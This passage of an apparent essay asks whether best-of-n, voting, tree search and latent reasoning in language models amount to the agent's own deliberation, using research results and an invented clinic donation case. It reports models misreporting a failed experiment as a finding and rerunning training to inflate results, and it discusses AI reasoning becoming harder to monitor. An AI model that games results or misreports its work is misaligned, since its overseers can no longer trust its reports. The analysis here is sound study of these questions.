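| | A writer who revises | Best-of-n and voting | Ordinary tree search | In-context aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the rejected version | On paper, or partly in memory | At most a score or a vote | The program has it, but the model can't read it | In the prompt |
| Diagnosis of the fault | Often, especially by experienced writers | None that reaches the model | Usually only a low score | Possible, if the model checks the candidates |
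| Change of goal | Possible at any time | None | None in the search rule | Possible in the new answer, but the program's instructions stay the same |
| Dependence on earlier attempts | Direct | None between candidates | Earlier scores decide where to continue | Direct |

Memory matters mainly because it makes the other three possible. A writer who remembers that an example confused readers can look for a simpler one. Remembering can also do harm, as it does for language models that read wrong drafts. In a 1991 study of engineers and students, David Jansson and Steven Smith found that people shown a flawed example design often copied its flaws. Discarding old attempts protects against this but loses whatever was right in them.

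Human revision differs most from sampling and search in diagnosis. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a number that could be zero. A mathematician who notices this can treat zero as a separate case and keep the rest of the proof. A best-of-n loop gives the proof a low score and keeps a different one, which may contain the same error. Tree search can return to the step before the division, but the model may write the same division again unless the program passes on the reason for the low score.

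Goals are harder to compare, because a language model can reinterpret a question within a single chain, much as the nurse changed her subject. In best-of-n, the scorer can penalise even a sensible reinterpretation, or reward it for reasons that played no part in the model's reasoning. The nurse, by contrast, both sets the new goal and judges her draft by it. AlphaProof Nexus comes closer to what the nurse does when it splits a gap in a proof into smaller statements, although the theorem it has to prove never changes.

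Access to earlier attempts doesn't guarantee good revision. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November none of six models met the standard on any task, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model scores its own candidates in a best-of-n loop, a preference like this could affect which one wins.

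In an earlier round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as 11 tasks for six models, GPT-6 Astra clearly failed to diagnose a problem in its own experiment. It ran a pilot on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the model then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. A researcher who had asked why the runs failed would have raised the token limit and rerun the pilot.

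In another test, models did use repeated attempts, but as a substitute for revision. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train language models. When they made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The models had built their own best-of-n loop, and their records show they knew it would inflate the results.

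These failures occurred on particular tasks and don't show that the models can't revise. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding. People fail in similar ways, like the students who corrected their spelling but left their arguments alone. Eight minutes of instruction made a large difference to those students.

### Where the comparison is unfair to machines

The comparison is between experienced writers and some of the simplest loops, but a person who glances at three holiday photographs and posts the brightest one is doing roughly what best-of-n does. A model may even have the advantage in some respects. In the HeavySkill experiments, GPT-5 read 16 full solutions in one prompt. A person would probably have to read them one at a time and take notes, and would probably still forget many of the details.

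It would also be unfair to demand that a model observe how its candidates arise, since people can't do this either. Dennett's deliberator doesn't choose which considerations come to mind. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. After Maier brushed against a cord and set it moving, many people solved the problem within a minute, but most of them didn't mention the hint when they explained how they got the idea.

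Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discuss this experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) and add one of their own. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when giving reasons for their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

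People can even defend a choice they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the rejected face instead of the chosen one. People missed most of these swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes citing features that the chosen face didn't have. A chain of thought picked by best-of-n selection at least contains no false account of why the program picked it.

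The writer's own filter is equally hidden. If a child suppresses an irrelevant sentence before it comes to mind, the child can't report it and a researcher can't recover it from a think-aloud protocol. We would still call the essay the child's own work, even though an unknown number of possible sentences were suppressed before the child could consider them.

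## When the same selection happens inside the network

Selection can also move from an outer loop into the language model itself, in three ways. The model can try and reject several approaches within one long chain of thought. Developers can train it on answers chosen by an earlier selection, so that one run can produce answers that used to take many runs. The model can also represent several alternatives in its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to each token, without writing them out.

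### Backtracking in a single chain

In the Game of 24, a tree search explores "4 + 9" and "10 − 4" on separate branches. A reasoning model can try both in one text. It might write that 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, get only 16 from 13 + 13 − 10, write "Wait", and go back to the original four numbers. The sampler only adds tokens, so the failed attempt stays in the text with the reason it failed, and every later step can depend on both.

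In 2024 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model on written-out searches in a similar number game, including the failed attempts. Its success rate on new problems was about 25 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct solutions. Later models, such as the early version of DeepSeek's R1, learned to backtrack without such examples.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied how R1 uses this ability. Its chains usually define the problem, work towards a first solution, and then re-examine that solution several times before the final answer. Early re-examinations often try a new approach, while later ones tend to return to approaches already tried, which the researchers call rumination. Each problem also has a best range of chain lengths, and accuracy drops substantially beyond it.

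So a chain can include the word "alternatively" and then set up the same equations, which adds nothing new to weigh. But if it identifies a flaw in one method and switches to another for that reason, it has compared the two, at least in the written text.

A program outside the model can also trigger the reconsideration. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had a program add the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50 to 57 percent, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The program made the model continue, but the model wrote the reasoning that followed.

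### Training on the survivors

Selection can also happen during training. In STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes a chain of thought for each of many questions with known answers. A program discards every chain that ends in a wrong answer. The researchers train the original model on the remaining chains, use the improved model to write new ones, and repeat.

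They tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J answered 36.6 percent correctly. It scored 60.0 percent when trained to give answers without reasoning, and 72.5 percent when trained with STaR. The STaR score was about as high as that of a model 30 times larger trained on the answers alone.

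When the model gets a question wrong, STaR also shows it the right answer and has it write a chain that leads there. The researchers then train the model on that chain as if it had never had the hint, so some of the training chains justify an answer the model had already been given. The filter also checks only the final answer, so on a question with five options, a chain of bad reasoning can pass by luck.

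DeepSeek used the same idea on a large scale. According to Marjanović and colleagues, it used an intermediate version of R1 to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered them extensively, and trained its base model afresh on them and 200,000 other examples.

In principle, a student network can reproduce the output of a selection exactly. Suppose it trains on chains that passed a test, and let $V$ be the chance that the original model's chain will pass if it continues from a given point. A perfect student chooses its next token with probability

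$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

This is the original probability multiplied by the factor by which the token changes the chance of passing. In the theatre problem, suppose half of the original chains begin with "let x be the number of adults" and 60 percent of them pass, while the other half begin with "let x be the number of children" and 20 percent of them pass. Overall, 40 percent pass, so the student should begin with the adults 75 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6/0.4).

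An outcome value model estimates the same quantity, $V$, when it scores partial chains in a tree search. A perfect student therefore writes as if it had such a scorer built in. But training only requires the right probabilities, which the student could also produce from a habit of starting with the adults, without estimating $V$ for each opening.

Best-of-n selection can be trained into a model in the same way. BOND, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, trains a model so that its single answers approximate the distribution of the original model's best of $n$. The effect compounds when the training is repeated. If a model perfectly learns to match its own best-of-2 output, the best of two answers from the new model matches the best of four from the original. After ten such rounds, a single answer would match the original's best of 1,024.

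The student trains on the selected chains, including any that were selected because the scorer made a mistake. In STaR, it never trains on the rejected chains or on a comparison between them and the selected ones. Gandhi's model also trained on failed attempts, so it could learn how to search as well as what result a search should reach.

### Alternatives in the activations

When the sampler picks a token, it discards the alternatives. Coconut, a method from Shibo Hao and colleagues, avoids this by feeding the network's final activations back in as the next input. Its developers start with a model that writes out its reasoning and gradually replace the written steps with these "latent thoughts". A latent thought could in principle represent several next steps at once, which researchers call superposition.

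The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that a model can follow several lines of reasoning this way. It is less clear whether trained models do so. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tested three kinds of system in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026).

The simplest method, Soft Thinking, needs no extra training. The network receives an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. If "market" has a probability of 67 percent, "beach" 24 and "moon" 9, the next input is a blend of all three. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the blends had almost the same effect as the single most probable token. Most consisted almost entirely of one token, since their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of a 95 to 5 split between two tokens. Where the probabilities were more evenly split, the candidates were usually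 prepositions or punctuation marks.

The researchers then trained Coconut on puzzles that require following a chain of made-up categories to decide, for example, which of two kinds of thing Rex is. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered 85.3 percent correctly with written steps and 99.0 percent with latent thoughts, but it did equally well when they removed the latent thoughts. Across four models, removing them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In Coconut, the final answer already dominated at the first latent step, whereas in the model with written steps, the correct next category dominated first and the final answer only at the end. Coconut had apparently learned a shortcut from the question to the answer.

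Models trained from scratch with latent thoughts behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5 percent with them and 13.8 percent without them, and the activations in its latent thoughts represented both the correct next step and other possible ones. The drop alone would be weak evidence of search, since a model that has always had latent thoughts may fail without them just because the input is unfamiliar. The activations are better evidence, but they come from very small models on a simplified puzzle with a vocabulary of 40 tokens.

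Other results conflict. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that, on arithmetic problems with several valid solutions, its model's latent steps carried more than one solution at a time. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared latent reasoning models with control models that lacked the supposed mechanism. The controls sometimes showed the same search-like patterns and sometimes the opposite ones, so such patterns alone aren't enough to establish that a model is searching.

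Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". At least in this case, an ordinary language model had two alternatives available and used one without writing the other.

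But a network can hold several alternatives without comparing them. The blend of "market", "beach" and "moon" contains three options but no reason to prefer any of them. In the rhyme, the first line also mentioned a carrot, which may have favoured "rabbit". Researchers could test this by replacing the carrot and checking whether the balance between the two rhyming words shifts.

### Recurrent depth and unwritten reasoning

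Latent thoughts feed activations back between tokens. A related design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, reuses layers before producing each token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes its activations through the same 22 layers twice and so gets 44 layers of computation from the weights of 22. In some looped designs, the network also computes how many passes each token gets.

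On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's new model, Astra, would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, the technique applies to part of the model. The source was anonymous, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He replied that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

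Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. Raschka adds that looping does not by itself suppress a chain of thought, and that a larger model could also need fewer written steps. None of this is evidence that Astra searches internally, because a network could use the extra passes either to compare alternatives or to carry out a single longer calculation.

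Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring that room by the longest sequence of dependent computations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Like the number of layers, this measure gives an upper limit on what a network could do between written steps but doesn't show what the network does there.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measures what 14 models can achieve when they can't write any reasoning before the answer. The questions came from 43 sets of tests. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This length has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the figure doesn't measure reasoning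 alone. It may also be too low, because reasoning models don't usually answer without written steps.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to work without written steps improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and that some changes in architecture improve it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence that better text prediction goes with a greater ability to work without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the most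 capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

These results show that visible steps are becoming less necessary for some problems, but not what has replaced them. A model might compare solutions internally, apply a direct method, or recognise a familiar type of problem. A person who says at once that 7 × 8 is 56 has usually remembered it, though they may once have worked it out by adding sevens.

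### Can two systems with the same answers differ?

If a student network can reproduce what an outer loop does, it may seem arbitrary to say that one deliberates and the other doesn't. The argument runs as follows:

1. An outer loop draws 16 chains for each question, discards 15 and returns the answer of the one it keeps.
2. A student trained on the loop's answers gives every possible answer to every question with the same probability as the loop, but does so at once, in a single run.
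3. Whether a system deliberates depends only on the answers it would give.
4. Therefore either both systems deliberate or neither does, and the location of the selection can't decide the matter.

The second premise is rarely true of real systems. Training the student to match the loop on a finite set of questions doesn't guarantee that it will match on new ones. For example, a loop with a proof checker can reject a bad proof of a new theorem, while the student has no checker to catch its mistakes. But a close match is possible on a narrow range of questions, and the argument is about what would follow if the match were perfect.

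The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives a reason to reject the third premise. Block imagines a machine that has to pass as a person in an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one, and sends the next sentence from it. After the judge replies, the machine repeats the process using the whole exchange so far.

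The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. If so, two systems could give the same answers even though only one of them deliberates.

The list would be far too long to store in any physical machine. Block accepts this, since his argument only needs the machine to be conceivable. Stuart Shieber later used the same fact to defend conversation as practical evidence of intelligence, because a machine small enough to exist couldn't pass a long test by looking up its replies. Storage limits also count in favor of the student network, whose weights can't hold a separate answer to every question. If it does well on a wide range of new questions, it must compute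 answers in some general way.

But a general method need not involve deliberation. A pocket calculator can multiply numbers that no one has ever multiplied before, without considering a rival answer. So Block's machine shows that we can't tell from the student's answers whether it deliberates. Hambly's definition supports this conclusion, because it makes deliberation an activity, and two systems can have the same tendencies to answer while only one of them engages in that activity.

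The student may therefore not have absorbed the teacher's deliberation. Suppose the teacher is a model that, unlike the selector in best-of-n, weighs the arguments. It reads 16 of them, finds a false assumption in the most popular one, and chooses another answer for that reason. Its developers then train a student on the questions and final answers alone. The student might learn to detect the false assumption and count it against the popular answer, or it might learn that questions with a certain wording have a certain answer.

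A chess player who has memorised an opening can make the same moves as the grandmasters who spent months analysing it. The moves are good because of that analysis, but the player isn't repeating it at the board. An opponent can expose the difference by playing a move the player hasn't memorised. By the argument's second premise, however, no question could distinguish the student model from its teacher. The usual check for basing, asking the same question with altered facts, would also give matching results, so we would have to examine their processing to tell them apart.

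Such a loss occurred in the Coconut models. As training replaced the written steps, accuracy rose, but the sequence of steps disappeared from the models' processing. Anyone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that the models now did the same reasoning silently.

The argument's conclusion is still partly right, because location alone doesn't decide whether there is deliberation. The reason is that a comparison can take place, or be missing, on either side of the boundary:

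| Where the selection happens | Something compares the alternatives | Nothing compares the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the run that produced them | An auditor model reads the competing steps where two chains diverge | A program keeps the shortest chain |
| Inside one run | A chain uses a flaw in one method as a reason to choose another | A student recalls an answer that won during training |

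Moving a selection inside the network can therefore add a comparison, remove one or leave things as they were. If developers train a network to prefer short chains, the rule is now in the weights, but the selection still depends only on length. If they let a model write out two methods in one chain instead of in separate runs, it can use each method to criticise the other.

The location of the selection does affect how easily people can check how it works. A developer can read the code of an outer loop and confirm that it compares only two numbers. For a selection in the activations, researchers need experiments like the one with "rabbit" and "habit", and they would also have to show that the reasons for each option affect which one is chosen.

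## Whose deliberation the selection is

The case for calling an outer loop's selection the AI agent's own thinking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To deliberate is to generate options and select among them for reasons.
2. The outer loop generates options and selects among them for reasons.
3. The outer loop is part of the agent.
4. Therefore, the selection is the agent's own deliberation.

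In one sense, a program selects "for reasons" if somebody had a reason for its selection rule. A developer may make a program keep the shortest answer, for example, because of evidence that short answers are more often right. But a spam filter also selects for reasons in this sense, and nobody thinks it deliberates. A defender can reply that the reasons must bear on the question itself and that the selection must respond to them. This stricter sense brings the first premise close to the conditions of weighing and basing, and makes it plausible. It also makes the second premise harder to establish, because the loop now has to respond to the reasons in the candidates.

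Even if the loop is part of the agent, a further step is still needed to show that the loop's selecting is something the agent does. The human immune system, for example, is part of a person. It generates a huge variety of antibodies, partly at random, and selects among them by multiplying the cells whose antibodies fit an invader. But the person doesn't decide which antibodies to make.

### One donation and six selectors

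A clinic that treats lung disease asks a language model whether to accept $400,000 from a tobacco company for a new scanner. The prompt includes the company's offer letter. In this invented case, the program draws four candidates:

| Candidate | Length | Answer | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 words | Accept | The scanner would find cancers earlier, and no other donor has come forward. |
| B | 190 words | Accept | The clinic can keep the gift private, so its patients will go on trusting it. |
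| C | 240 words | Refuse | The letter requires the company's name over the scanner room, where patients who are trying to stop smoking would see it. |
| D | 45 words | Accept | The money will do more good in a clinic than in a tobacco company's bank account. |

B is wrong about the letter, and C contains the fact that shows it. Suppose we keep these four texts fixed and change only the selector:

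| Selector | Result | Weighing across the four | Basing | Ownership by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A die | Accept, three times in four | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A shortest-text rule | D: accept | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A vote counter | Accept, by 3 to 1 | Fails | Partly met, through the candidates | Fails |
| A company's reward model, scoring each candidate separately | B: accept, by 7.4 points to C's 7.1 | Fails, though it may weigh points within each | Met as far as the scores follow the reasons | Fails |
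| The same network, reading all four | Refuse, unless the company gives up the naming clause | Can be met | Can be met | Disputed |
| A human editor, reading all four | The same | Met | Met | Fails |

Deleting the sentence about the company's name from C shows how the selectors differ. The die, the length rule and the vote counter behave exactly as before. The reward model may give C a lower score, but B keeps its 7.4 because the reward model scores B in a separate run. Only the editor and the network that reads all four candidates can treat B differently because of what C contains. They can also recommend something that no candidate proposed, such as asking the company to drop the clause.

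If a die roll picks one of four independent candidates, few people would call the selection deliberation. Each possible answer has the same probability as it would if the model ran once, so the roll adds nothing, and any deliberation must have happened within the selected candidate.

People disagree more about the vote counter, because agreement among votes can be evidence. But nobody has an answer key to show how far to trust that agreement on a question like this, and the three votes to accept rest on different arguments, one of which is mistaken.

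Judgments about the reward model depend on whether one examines only B or all four chains. In B alone, one sees an argument that the model scored and approved, perhaps after weighing its merits. Examining all four shows that B won by 0.3 points without anything comparing its assumption with C's fact. Even the network that reads all four may fail the first two conditions if it only counts three votes for accepting, as the small models did in the experiment that swapped answers between chains.

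The second premise is therefore true of only some loops. A defender can restrict the argument to those loops, but then it no longer covers sampling and voting in general.

### What counts as the agent

Engineers often accept the third premise as a matter of definition. They call the program around a model its harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts the control flow, including feedback loops, as part of the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness.

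Yet engineers who define agents this way usually assign the reasoning to the model alone. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of a harness, but it does find a recurring division of labour in which the model supplies the reasoning and the harness supplies tools and constraints. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". A loop that discards three of four answers does second-guess them, so it does work that this definition leaves to the model.

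*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes an adaptive loop, in which each step depends on what the program observed in the previous one, from an orchestrator that follows a fixed plan. Drawing four candidates and keeping one is a fixed plan, while a tree search is adaptive. These definitions help engineers decide what to build, and under them the loop can be part of the agent, but they don't show that the loop's actions are the agent's own.

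Philosophers have asked the related question of what, if anything, in a language model has beliefs or makes choices. Their answers imply different things about A, C and D, the candidates the clinic never reads when the reward model keeps B.

#### The network

If the agent is the network, all four candidates are its work, and so is everything it writes for other users. But it selects among the four only if the program also uses it as the scorer or reader. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises three reasons the philosopher of mind David Chalmers gives against identifying the agent with the network: a model is an abstract object that might never run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it.

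Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that questions about what a system represents mainly concern the network, while questions about how it is disposed to act mainly concern the chatbot. Developers build a chatbot by sampling from the network, so the sampler is already part of the chatbot. A program that samples four times and keeps one answer could be part of it too, but that wouldn't make the selection an act of judgment.

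Identifying the agent with a piece of hardware works worse. A single conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can process many conversations at once. If A and C ran on one chip and B and D on another, the number of agents would depend on how the data centre scheduled its work.

#### The conversation thread

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definitions. An instance is a running copy of a model, and one instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier one's conversational history as its context. A thread is a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour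 as if it believed something, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have one.

Suppose the clinic has been discussing its budget with the model. When the program draws four candidates, the thread splits into four branches. If the program keeps B, only B's text goes on to the next instance, and the branches that wrote A, C and D end. Something outside the thread decides which branch continues, so the thread itself doesn't choose B. If one instance reads all four candidates instead, the branches rejoin, and the comparison takes place within the thread.

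Congdon largely agrees with Chalmers but describes the thing we talk to as a combination of the network's weights, the context and the inference algorithm, the procedure for producing text from the network. Best-of-n selection is arguably such a procedure, so the combination might include the selector. Congdon also thinks threads exist, if at all, at the level of single tokens, because a program could probably alternate between two companies' models at every token and still produce a coherent answer.

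Beckmann and Butlin defend a narrower unit, one model's processing of one conversation. For each token, the network stores numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, this gives the prediction at the 101st token 64,000 links to earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin argue that these links can carry states resembling beliefs and intentions, such as the planned rhyme with "rabbit", so a run carries forward much more than its text.

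No such link connects candidate A with candidate C. When the same network rereads a conversation from the beginning, it rebuilds almost the same internal states. But in a prompt that contains all four candidates, most of them follow different text than they did when the network wrote them, so the network's internal states for them will differ too. The network reading the candidates is therefore less closely connected to them than one step of a chain is to the next.

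The views also differ when the reader is another company's model. Chalmers would allow the thread to continue through a change of model. For Beckmann and Butlin, a different model means a different mind, because the new model can't use the first one's stored numbers and has to compute its own.

#### The character

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the mind in the character the user talks to. They argue that a character plausibly exists, with beliefs and desires, if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation more efficiently than describing the hardware does. On their view, it doesn't matter how many copies of a model, or how many different models, sustain the character.

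The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks it is an illusion that a user has one lasting partner in a conversation. A different machine may process each step, and Birch thinks a transcript connects those steps no better than medical notes connect one doctor with the next. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of the same model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions.

If the agent is the character, the discarded candidates were never its thoughts, because they never entered the conversation. A line Shakespeare crossed out isn't something Hamlet considered and rejected. The selector can still shape the character, even though the character doesn't make the selection. For example, a reward model that always scores cautious candidates higher will make the character predictably cautious.

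Beckmann and Butlin discuss two other views that connect minds with personas. Experiments suggest that some personas, such as the helpful assistant, correspond to identifiable regions of the network's internal activity. On their model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms that contribute to behaviour when one persona is active, so all four candidates could come from one mind even though no run had access to another. On their instance-persona view, a mind belongs to one persona within one conversation, so the four runs would presumably contain four minds.

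#### The whole system

Sumers and colleagues offer the best support for the third premise. In their framework, the agent's code contains its decision procedure, which proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one, for instance by highest value or majority vote. They treat this code as a kind of memory that holds knowledge of how to do things, alongside the knowledge in the network's weights. On this view, the discarded candidates are options within the agent's own decision process.

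They suggest using control and coupling to decide what belongs to the agent. An offline copy of Wikipedia that only the agent can edit is part of its memory, while the public website is part of its environment. Prompts for proposing and evaluating belong to one agent if developers designed them to depend on each other, and may belong to two if each is useful separately. By this test, a reward model the company built specifically for this network is part of the agent, but one it also sells to other developers for their models probably isn't. The human editor is outside the agent because the program can't control them.

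Sumers and colleagues add that practitioners may choose whichever framing they prefer, as long as it is consistent and useful. This is reasonable advice for engineers, but it weakens the third premise, because if the boundary is partly a matter of choice, placing the selector inside it requires a further reason.

Of these views, only the whole-system view, and perhaps Congdon's, implies that a selection is the agent's no matter what makes it. A selection made by rolling a die inside the system would then be the agent's as much as one made by carefully reading all four arguments, so the fact that a selection is the agent's in this sense can't show that the agent deliberates.

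### Standards that come from someone else

Even if the reward model is part of the system, its standard may seem to belong to the company. If the company replaced the reward model with one that favours refusing donations, the network could write the same four arguments as before, but the system would now advise the clinic to refuse.

But a standard can come from someone else and still be one's own. The company also trained the network, so if origin settled the question, the four arguments wouldn't be the network's own either. A doctor on the clinic's board may apply a code of medical ethics that she didn't write. The code counts as her standard because she can reason with it, notice where it fits badly and argue for an exception. The network can't do any of this with the reward model's standard while it writes its candidates, because the standard affects only what happens to them afterwards.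 A developer could change this by writing the standard into the prompt, where the network could apply it to the letter or object to it.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about where a system's reliability comes from. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposes that a language model should suggest plans and external critics should check them. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and can be language models. The critics' objections go back to the model, which tries again. If the hard critics are sound, any plan they all accept is correct, however the model produced it. The model determines which plans the system can find, because the critics can only accept plans it proposes.

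Kambhampati and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Tree of Thoughts. They regard its tree as a way to produce varied prompts, which researchers designed for each problem, and they say any guarantee of correctness comes from an external check. In the Game of 24, arithmetic can serve as that check.

They supported their position with results that are now out of date. Only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked without help, and letting GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to a colouring puzzle made the results worse because it rejected some correct ones. With a verifier's feedback, success on a block-stacking task rose to 82 percent within 15 rounds. Models have since become much better at planning and proof, but even a very capable model's opinion that a plan is correct doesn't guarantee that it is. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) likewise argued that adding external verifiers to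 o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives guarantees to the combined system, not to the model alone.

Guaranteeing that an answer is correct is different from deliberating, however. An accountant may rely on a calculator for a correct total and still be the one who deliberates about whether a client can afford a house. A hard critic could check little in the clinic's question, perhaps the price of the scanner and the wording of the clause. No verifier can establish whether earlier diagnoses matter more than patients' trust. Kambhampati's argument is therefore strongest where there is least to weigh. His framework also gives the model a larger role than best-of-n does, because the model receives the critics' reasons and can respond to them.

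Kambhampati and colleagues also worry about people guiding a model by hand, which they compare to the case of Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small, unintended movements by people who knew the answer. Someone who keeps prompting a model until its plan looks right may likewise be supplying the reasoning, so Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the inner loop.

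A clinic director who already wants to refuse the money could ask the model, get "accept", and ask again in fresh conversations until it recommends refusal. If the model recommends refusal in a quarter of its runs, ten attempts will produce at least one refusal 94 percent of the time. The final answer reflects the director's opinion, although the model wrote the whole argument. If the director instead asks, "Did you read the clause about our scanner room?", the director also supplies the decisive consideration.

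But a prompted model can still do its own reasoning, just as a student whose teacher asks "Are you sure?" may find the mistake without further help. Pfungst's method suggests a test in which someone who hasn't read the letter asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, good or bad. If the model then corrects its mistakes and keeps its sound answers, the questioner can't be supplying the reasons.

### Candidates that the agent never meets

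Suppose the reward model selects B, and the clinic then asks why the system preferred it to an argument for refusing. On the next run, the language model has the letter and B's text but not C's. It can discuss the naming clause, but any claim that it weighed B against C would be false.

Jones, Dennett's job-seeker, doesn't decide against an idea that never occurs to her. We credit her with turning down Chicago because she had both jobs in mind. A defender can point out that people, too, are unaware of most of the ideas their minds reject. But if this unconscious filtering is the right comparison, the loop resembles the process that brings considerations to Jones's attention, and its selection comes before deliberation.

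A deliberator doesn't need to remember the alternatives afterwards. Someone might weigh four options in the evening, write down a decision and wake up having forgotten the other three. The deliberation was still theirs, because they had access to the options when they compared them. In best-of-n, the network that wrote the candidates never has this access.

### One thinker or four

The four runs may not belong to a single thinker. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher quoted in *one reason why we might be especially uncertain about ai*, describes a view on which each simultaneous instance of a model is "a separate candidate for selfhood in its own right". *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes the identity of a self from the number of systems that realise it, so two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate subjects whose welfare might matter. On this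 view, the clinic has consulted four identical advisers, and none of them chooses which report the clinic receives.

The runs could belong to one thinker even though they have no contact with each other. If an adviser wrote four reports and after each one took a drug that erased her memory of the last hour, her reports would be as isolated from each other as the four runs are, but we would still say that one person wrote them. However, if an assistant then picked the shortest report, the adviser still wouldn't have compared them. Having a single thinker therefore doesn't show that the selection is that thinker's own deliberation.

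Having several thinkers doesn't rule out deliberation either. Members of a hiring committee can deliberate together by answering each other's arguments, but four advisers who send sealed reports to a clerk can't. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof exchanged messages, so they were closer to a committee than four independent runs are. The number of thinkers affects who owns the deliberation, but there is no deliberation about the alternatives unless something compares their arguments.

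### Adopting a choice after the fact

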